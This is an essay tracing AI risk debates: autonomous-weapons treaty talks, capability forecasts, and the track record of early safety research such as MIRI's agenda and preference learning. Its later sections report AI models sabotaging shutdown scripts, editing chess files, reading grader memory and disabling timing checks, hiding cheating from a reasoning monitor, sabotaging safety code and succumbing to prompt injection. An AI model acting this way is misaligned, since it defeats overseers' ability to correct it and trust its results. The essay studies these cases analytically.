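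Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the expert group, warned in March 2026 that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments". The group's mandate ran out that year. At a conference that ended on 21 November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, and campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead asked the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. *Nations at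 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

Sharkey asked for international guidelines in 2008, so even if the group finishes on schedule, the process will have taken twenty years. That is a good reason to start early on anything that needs a treaty. It is weaker evidence that starting even earlier would have produced one, because the obstacle was opposition from powerful states, and more time might not have changed their interests. The treaty's supporters could, however, have negotiated outside the convention, without its consensus rule, as other governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not have bound Russia or the United States, but it might have set a standard while the weapons were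 rare. That may still be possible. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in only a few instances so far.

### Whether distant worries crowd out present ones

Winfield's complaint about robot rights has since become one of the most common objections to talk of existential risk. In 2009, a panel of AI researchers was similarly sceptical of remote dangers. In June 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

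That reply is a little too easy, since time and money are limited and people have to choose. But the objection also requires evidence that talk of distant dangers caused some loss elsewhere. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and questions the causal steps. One premise is that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development which followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that it caused anyone to neglect present harms. The paper does allow that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

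The history of robot ethics does little to support the objection. Winfield and his colleagues criticised the robot rights paper, but their article was mostly about weapons and care. At the UN, states that wanted fewer limits on their weapons blocked the treaty, and interest in robot rights played no visible part. Some people also work on both kinds of danger. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, condemned the Geneva outcome because autonomous weapons were already enabling atrocities.

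The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different risks. If fear of catastrophe displaces concern about immediate harms, people who had just read about catastrophe should have cared less about harms such as biased decisions. These participants became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

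This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other harms. The sample was large enough that a substantial drop in concern should have been visible. But a few headlines in a survey are a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Concern is also less limited than legislative time, since people can say they are very worried about both extinction and bias, while a legislature that spends an afternoon on one can't spend it on the other.

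*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. Their claim could be true even if everyone in the public remained as worried about those harms as before, because the public doesn't set summit agendas or choose ministers' advisers.

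A proper test of the distraction charge would follow grants, parliamentary hearings and draft laws over several years and estimate what each institution would have done otherwise. The answer may differ between institutions. A foundation set up to reduce catastrophic risks might have spent its AI money on preventing pandemics instead, in which case researchers studying biased algorithms would have gained nothing. Crowding out is more likely in a parliamentary committee that has time for only one inquiry into AI. If its members choose to investigate the risk of extinction, they must leave hiring software for another year.

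## How soon the capabilities came

Whether a committee should spend its only inquiry on a distant problem depends partly on how distant the problem is. Many AI researchers have estimated how far off advanced AI was, and by December 2026 some of those estimates could be compared with events.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to consider how their field might affect society. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng.

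In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One of its groups suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to shorter-term problems. Horvitz and Selman saw little resemblance to 1975, when biologists had needed to respond urgently to a new ability to modify genes, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

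The panel took a different approach to crime. Its members thought that criminals or hostile governments might one day build malicious software that learned about its victims and acted against them in secret. They knew of no such case but still recommended research on security, cryptography and detecting intruders "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". They could easily imagine how existing viruses and worms might improve, whereas some of them felt that "intelligence explosion" still needed a better definition.

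The panel gave no dates, and no intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can call its main judgement wrong. But in his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", and said that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply information about their surroundings. Selman said that even Stanley, a self-driving car of 2005, drove "blind". Once perception began to work, researchers could combine it with those older techniques.

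Even if each technique improves gradually, a system that needs all of them can become much more capable within a few years once the last one arrives. This complicates Hanson's argument that progress comes in small steps.

Perception improved because of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. He still listed common sense as an open problem. One example is knowing what "it" refers to when a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that it is the table, and language models now answer such questions easily.

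### Centuries away

Unlike the panel, Ng suggested a timescale when he dismissed the danger in 2015. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* quotes him as saying that AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", though he added that he didn't know.

In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng again compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He explained that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by people, and that the supply of labelled data limited what this method could do. Researchers hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, but none could predict when it would come.

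That admission weakens the comparison. People can see most of the steps between today and a crowded Mars, and each would take a long time. If nobody can predict a breakthrough in AI, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away. Language models soon provided a breakthrough, because they learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label. By 2020 they could write fluently about almost any subject. The obstacle Ng described had lasted about five years, though his claim that AI will not turn on people for hundreds of years is still untested.

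Hanson argued more carefully for a long wait. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Researchers usually said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted that answer because they gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He reasoned that people should lose their jobs at about the same time as computers became able to do everything more cheaply.

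Hanson preferred to ask people who had worked in one part of AI for twenty years how far that part had come in that time. If they said it had come a tenth of the way to human ability, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. He also thought the boom of the 2010s looked like earlier ones, when people had been just as impressed by the latest demonstrations. In the 1960s, some believed that a machine that could play chess well could do anything.

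Hanson's method assumes that the pace stays the same, and he said that past experience would be irrelevant if conditions changed. They were already changing. Selman had noted commercial interest on a scale the field had never seen. The method also doesn't account for a technique that solves problems in many parts of AI at once, because each specialist sees only the obstacles in their own part. Hanson didn't expect such a technique because he believed that intelligence consists of a great many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks.

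Language models count against that belief, since one model can write programs, translate and discuss law. Hanson could answer that the model has learned thousands of small skills from its training text, which is close to what he meant by many tools. But even if he is right about what intelligence consists of, a single training method supplied many of the tools together. His forecast covers the century to 2119, so it may still prove correct.

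### What researchers expected

Surveys gave earlier dates than either Ng or Hanson. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which reached 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and followed similar rounds in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a related survey from 2019.

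| Year of survey | What machines would be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

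The definitions differ, so only the rounds of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are closely comparable. The date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next year, during which companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4. There was little sign of this shift in earlier forecasts. In 2019, the year before GPT-3, another of the averages in *Forecasting AI Progress* had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Researchers seem to have revised their views mostly after seeing the products.

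The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task put a 50% chance 17 years away. Those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. When asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, respondents put the date at 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years between two similar events. Hanson was right that answers like these are unreliable, but their inconsistency is no reason to prefer the later date.

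Low response rates were a further problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report of the 2016 survey round, used answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted, or 21 per cent. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. In 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of another group of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81 per cent, while another quarter put it at only 30 per cent.

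### Mathematics, software and AI research in 2026

AI solved one of those problems in September 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as saying he had discovered a proof "working with Claude". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several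 independent programs had checked it.

The 2023 survey's forecast for this task was therefore off by more than twenty years. An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success in 2026, so one early result does not prove the forecast unreasonable. But the same researchers also named the occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, and the most common category was computing and mathematics.

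AI made rapid progress in software too. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes how AI models became "really good at finding bugs" that year. Every Lean proof relies on a small program called the kernel. People had found very few serious flaws in it over many years, but 2026 brought a short spike of discoveries, which also affected other proof checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a proof of its own reliability, in time for the community to use it on the Riemann hypothesis. Attackers can use the same skill to find flaws in other people's software, which is close to what the 2009 panel wanted defenders to prepare for.

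The panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion are harder to assess. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help, which suggests that AI has begun to contribute substantially to improving AI. An explosion would also require each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and the speed-up could level off instead. Opinion among researchers has nevertheless moved a long way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it might happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

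### LeCun's cat

Others had given a date, but Yann LeCun gave a condition. In a 2023 Financial Times interview, reported in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*, he applied his comparison with early jets to regulation. Business Insider quotes him as calling the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could "even rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities". He said that language models could not plan or really reason, and that human-level intelligence required several conceptual breakthroughs.

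The condition concerns how a system learns, not what it can do. A kitten learns to jump onto a shelf after a few attempts, a skill that a language model doesn't acquire by training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun's view in 2025 that larger language models would not reach human-level AI. He wanted systems that learn how the world works from their senses, remember consistently, and use that knowledge to plan.

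LeCun has largely kept to this position. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggled with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the same event, adds that he thought AI mostly replayed what people already knew, except in mathematics and software.

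Those are large exceptions, because a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can reason in at least one demanding subject, whatever was true of the models of 2023. But LeCun's point about the physical world is still a good one. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years and of solving a Millennium problem within 27. Mathematics came first, and a robot that can wire a house is still some way off. An AI that had to keep power stations and chip factories running without people would need many physical skills like these.

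AI may become dangerous before it meets the cat condition. A program that finds flaws in software can do serious damage without learning as efficiently as a cat, and so can one that speeds up the development of more capable programs. LeCun also gave no test that other people could use to determine when the condition had been met. Someone could reasonably use the condition to judge whether AI is on the way to replacing people altogether, but it is a poor guide to when other risks need attention.

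LeCun also changed how he compared AI to jets. In 2023 he used the comparison to argue for putting off regulation. In Seoul in 2026, he said that developing AI was safer than building jets if there were proper safety standards, and this claim assumed that somebody would set them. He still opposed slowing AI down, and he expected it to improve gradually in many fields, with no sudden arrival of a machine able to dominate humanity. This view is about how manageable AI will be, and it doesn't depend on how soon human-level AI arrives.

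### When the forecasts came too early

The sceptics had good reason to distrust optimistic forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

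No computer beat the world chess champion until 1997, and the one that did could do almost nothing else. The people who had advised patience were far more accurate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that Donald Michie took at a lecture series in London in 1972. Most respondents thought that something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, and it had not arrived by 2022.

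Waiting seems to have been right in that period. If governments had believed Simon and trained thousands of specialists to control the machines of 1985, most of them would have spent their careers on programs that followed hand-written rules. They could hardly have studied large neural networks, because nobody had the data or the computers to build them.

These failures also help explain the later mistakes. When Horvitz and Selman described progress as disappointing, they were comparing it with the hopes of earlier decades. Hanson cited the previous booms as a reason to discount the current one. Learning from that history was sensible, but by the 2010s some people were treating past false alarms as evidence that a great deal of work remained, even though little can be inferred from them about how much was left.

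### What the dates can settle

Forecasters have therefore been wrong in both directions. In the 1960s optimists concluded from early successes that the rest would be easy, and in the 2000s many researchers expected slow progress to continue. Short-term forecasts have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research, although Todd found that experts had underestimated progress over eighteen months. The forecasters in Epoch's study expected advanced AI much sooner than most researchers did, so they may not be typical.

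A long forecast is more useful as a range than as a single date. The researchers who in 2023 gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 also gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027. Quoting only the later date leaves out the part that matters most for deciding whether to prepare. On the simple calculation at the beginning of this history, a 10 per cent chance favours starting now only for work that would keep more than nine-tenths of its value. Cotton-Barratt's point that few people would be ready for an early arrival makes the case for starting now considerably stronger.

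None of this shows how dangerous advanced AI is. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of mathematical ability but reveals almost nothing about whether people can control the system that helped find it. In 2015 Ng argued mainly that the risk was far off, so he would need a new reason to dismiss it today. The 2009 panel and LeCun also doubted that people would lose control of AI, and how AI systems behave is much better evidence on that question than when they learned to prove theorems.

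If capabilities arrive early, there is less time to prepare, even if the danger turns out to be small. AI is now helping to build its successors, so people who still expect a long wait for machines that can wire a house may have to prepare much sooner for machines that can do research.

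## Whether early safety research proved useful

An early start helps only if people can use the extra time well, and deferrers doubt that anyone can do useful work before the systems exist. Two groups of researchers tried anyway in the 2010s. One worked on a mathematical theory of ideal reasoners, which it hoped would apply to any advanced AI. The other studied the learning systems of the time, and one of its methods later helped turn language models into chatbots.

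### MIRI and the ideal agent

The abstract research came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. MIRI announced its research agenda and six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought almost any advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred.

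Soares and Fallenstein explained their aim with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

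One problem on the agenda was how a program should choose between cooperating with and betraying an exact copy of itself. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and leads the program to betray, even though the copy is bound to do the same. Another problem was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but someone can know exactly how a complicated machine is built and still be unsure what it will do. The agenda also covered corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. In the simplest version, an AI should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press.

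The researchers made progress on some of these problems. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano described programs that read each other's code and each cooperate if they can prove the other will, without letting a hostile program exploit them. In 2016 MIRI published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them over time. No bettor with limited computing power can win unlimited money by betting at those probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow for practical use. The researchers found only a partial solution to the shutdown button problem.

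Companies built language models by training large neural networks on text, without using any of these results. Soares and Fallenstein had allowed that people might reach superintelligence with methods they didn't understand, but doubted that anyone could then align it. So the fact that companies didn't use their theory doesn't prove that AI can be made safe without one. But engineers who had to make actual models safer found little in it to apply, as advocates of deferral had predicted.

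Some of the questions raised by early safety research have stayed relevant longer than its answers. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of maths problems. In 2019 a MIRI researcher helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which was also theoretical but dealt with systems that learn. It describes how a trained network might acquire a goal of its own and behave well during training to protect that goal. The paper's lead author, Evan Hubinger, later ran experiments on that possibility at Anthropic.

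### What MIRI concluded

MIRI has judged its 2014 agenda separately from the research that followed it. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to this newer, mostly unpublished research, which sought a basis for safe AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the newer research had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

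The 2014 agenda continued on a smaller scale until June 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the team working on it. MIRI praised the team's work, but Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results in time. One employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. By December 2024, MIRI said that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster and that only an international suspension of frontier research was likely to avert it.

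Proponents of deferral can take MIRI's complaint that time ran short as an admission that the research was premature, but starting later would have left even less time. The research began too late if the theory is essential and needs forty years, and it should not have begun at all if future AI never needs the theory. We cannot tell from the evidence so far which is true.

The 2017 programme was more clearly misdirected. By then, neural networks had already transformed image recognition and beaten the best Go players, which was good evidence that gradient descent would matter. MIRI had also started an agenda for machine learning systems in 2016 and could have put its main effort there.

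### Problems that researchers could test

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued that discussion of superintelligence often became speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study the same kinds of accident in existing systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Language models and the agents built on them have since shown similar faults.

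| Problem | What the robot might do | A similar fault in later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase to finish sooner | A coding agent deletes a customer's database |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | A model alters the tests and leaves the program broken |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone because nobody can check every item | People approve long answers that they can't verify |
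| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | An agent tries risky commands on a live system |
| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor | Safety training fails on unusual requests |

This is a good record for a paper that appeared four years before GPT-3. MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap between these problems and its own, so the choice of topics doesn't fully explain the difference. Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments for each problem that other researchers could run on ordinary computers, then compare results.

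The paper's success complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that useful safety research was possible long before AGI, but the paper chose its problems well partly because it focused on existing technology. Hanson had recommended much the same approach.

### How learning from preferences works

*Concrete Problems* suggested training a model to predict the reward a person would give, so that a system could learn from a small number of human judgements. A year later, two of its authors helped show that this could work with modern neural networks.

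Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs for tasks whose goal is hard to write down. A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to define one in terms of a robot's joints. So they showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and asked which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers. It gives each clip a score, *R*, and converts the scores into a probability:

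chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clips A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73 per cent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's answers. The first program then practises with the reward model's scores in place of a human judge, while people keep comparing new clips.

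With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as those with access to the true score. Results on Atari games were mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The paper also found that learning a reward from comparisons, which had reduced one source of reward hacking, created another. In one set of tests, the researchers replaced the human judges with software that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, the game-playing program sometimes learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

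OpenAI researchers first used the method on language models in 2019, and then to improve summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to requests of almost any kind. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because text containing a question often continues that way. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests. The team used the rankings to train a reward model that scores answers, and then trained the language model further to produce answers with high scores.

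The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It was no less biased than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned it with the preferences of their contractors and researchers rather than with human values in general.

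OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies adopted it. Research on simulated robots and Atari games thus became part of a widely used product in about five and a half years. The research closely matched what later systems needed. The method has not solved alignment, since people can reward an answer that merely sounds right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users excessively, and the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' ratings.

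### The charge that safety research sped AI up

Preference learning helped make language models pleasant and predictable enough to sell. If advanced AI is dangerous, that may have been a bad result of safety research.

A critic pressed the point in 2023 in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.) The critic believed that preference learning was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this race had led to about $10 billion of extra investment, and thought it had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

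Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well. He said ChatGPT had shown the public what language models could already do, which people would have discovered soon anyway. He estimated the effect of releasing it at one to four weeks. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users that February, as a product trained without the method, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

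Both estimates are guesses, and even the larger one is under four months. The critic was more worried that other companies would join the race and make regulation harder, but nobody measured that effect.

Christiano's main defence of preference learning was that others would soon have done the same work. If so, it did little harm, but it also deserves little credit for making chatbots safer. Anyone who claims the early start brought a large benefit must also accept that it contributed more to the acceleration. The method may still have been worthwhile if several years of experience with controllable models were worth more than the few weeks lost to acceleration.

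MIRI mostly avoided this problem by keeping much of its later research secret, because it feared helping people build superintelligence. Its published theory probably did little to speed up AI, but that is because developers had hardly any use for it.

### Alexander's three problems after ten years

In his 2015 essay on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gave three examples of problems that people could usefully study in advance. Models released since then are a fair test of his choices.

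He was most clearly right that systems trained by reward would tamper with the measure of their success. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at one set of AI research tasks. In one attempt to write a fast program, the model found the correct answer in the grading software's memory, returned it as its own and disabled the timing check. It cheated in only 0.7 per cent of attempts at a larger set of software tasks, where it usually could not read the scoring code. In 2026 METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at another company, apparently mainly to learn how a test was scored.

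Alexander was less accurate about when the problem would appear. He thought that even a human-level AI might be unable to tamper with its own reward, but the problem appeared much sooner, in models that researchers could safely examine. This weakens his case for solving it entirely in advance, although a more capable model might still hide its cheating better.

His second problem, that a stranger could control an AI with an enormous promise or threat, has hardly mattered so far. There seems to be no documented case of a widely used model being controlled this way. Language models don't usually choose by multiplying probabilities and payoffs, and they were trained on text by people who mostly ignore such offers. Strangers can take control of them more simply, by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, and philosophers' work on Pascal's wager doesn't help against that. When Anthropic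 tested a version of Claude that operates a web browser in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new defences and 11.2 per cent with them.

The remaining problem was literal-minded obedience, in which a system carries out a request in a way that nobody wanted. In early 2025 Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a very strong program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of games, for instance by editing the file that recorded the position, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 11 per cent. Yet today's models rarely misunderstand what people mean. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating had matched the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time.

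The early theorists predicted an important feature of later AI systems without having seen such a system. Alexander foresaw that an AI might fully understand an order and still not follow its spirit. Soares and Fallenstein made the same point with an analogy: people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction don't give up contraception.

### From naming a problem to fixing it

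Predicting a fault is of limited use if it doesn't help anyone fix the fault sooner. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible approaches to reward hacking but warned that a full solution seemed very difficult. One approach was to set trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that reveal when a system tries to cheat, though they noted that a capable system might recognize the trip wires. Nine years later, one of the most advanced models was still cheating on almost a third of one set of tasks.

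The most informative results came from experiments on recent models. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to read another model's written reasoning and caught a good deal of cheating. When they penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it. That November, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat at programming also began to misbehave in other ways, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, though the model continued to cheat.

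Nobody could have discovered that remedy in 2016, since it depends on how a language model interprets an instruction. Early work gave these researchers a name for the problem and a reason to look for it, and may have saved them some time. For reward hacking, those who argued for deferral were largely right that practical remedies could not be developed until the systems existed. Preference learning is a counterexample, because its inventors had a usable method before there was a chatbot to use it on.

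### Growth, course setting and Ord's advice

In 2014, Ord advised putting growth and course setting ahead of most specific research for a decade. That decade ended in 2024, so we can compare his advice with what happened.

The field grew. Alexander complained in 2015 that Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times as much from one boxing match as the world had ever spent on AI risk. Reports put Mayweather's earnings above $200 million, which implies total spending of around $20 million. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave about twenty times that amount. The number of people rose more slowly. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom roughly 600 did technical research. The total grew by about 40 per cent a year. His count depends on who qualifies, and it probably misses many people at universities and large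 companies.

These figures support Ord's view that early recruits can lead to many later ones, but they don't show that recruitment caused the growth. Many people joined the field because ChatGPT alarmed them, and AI companies hired safety staff as their products spread. Early research also attracted people. *Concrete Problems* gave machine learning students a list of projects that their supervisors could take seriously, and preference learning gave them a method to improve. Ord had made an exception for research that attracts academics, but that exception turned out to cover some of the decade's most important technical work. Anyone who followed his main advice and ignored the exception would have put off work on preference learning until after ChatGPT.

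Ord's advice on course setting looks better. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities before it concentrated on research, which is close to the order he recommended. It then spent years on research directions that its leaders later abandoned. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, partly because politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI might have learned this sooner by asking them, although they would have been harder to persuade before ChatGPT. A modest effort to check which kind of AI was likely to come first, and who might listen to a warning, could have been more useful than several additional theorists.

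### What deferral would need to be true

Deferral would have been the better choice only if someone else had developed preference learning by the time chatbots needed it. That is quite possible. Christiano and colleagues built on a long line of earlier research, including two systems from 2012 that learned from human or simulated comparisons. Their experiments were also cheap, costing about $25 in computing and $36 in labour for an Atari game. A team that started when GPT-3 appeared in 2020 would have had more than two years before ChatGPT, which might have been enough.

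The best evidence for deferral came from Christiano. He wrote in 2023 that most of the research meant to follow preference learning had not worked well on models as weak as GPT-3, so people "could have just waited" and studied other approaches in the meantime. He had expected methods such as debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

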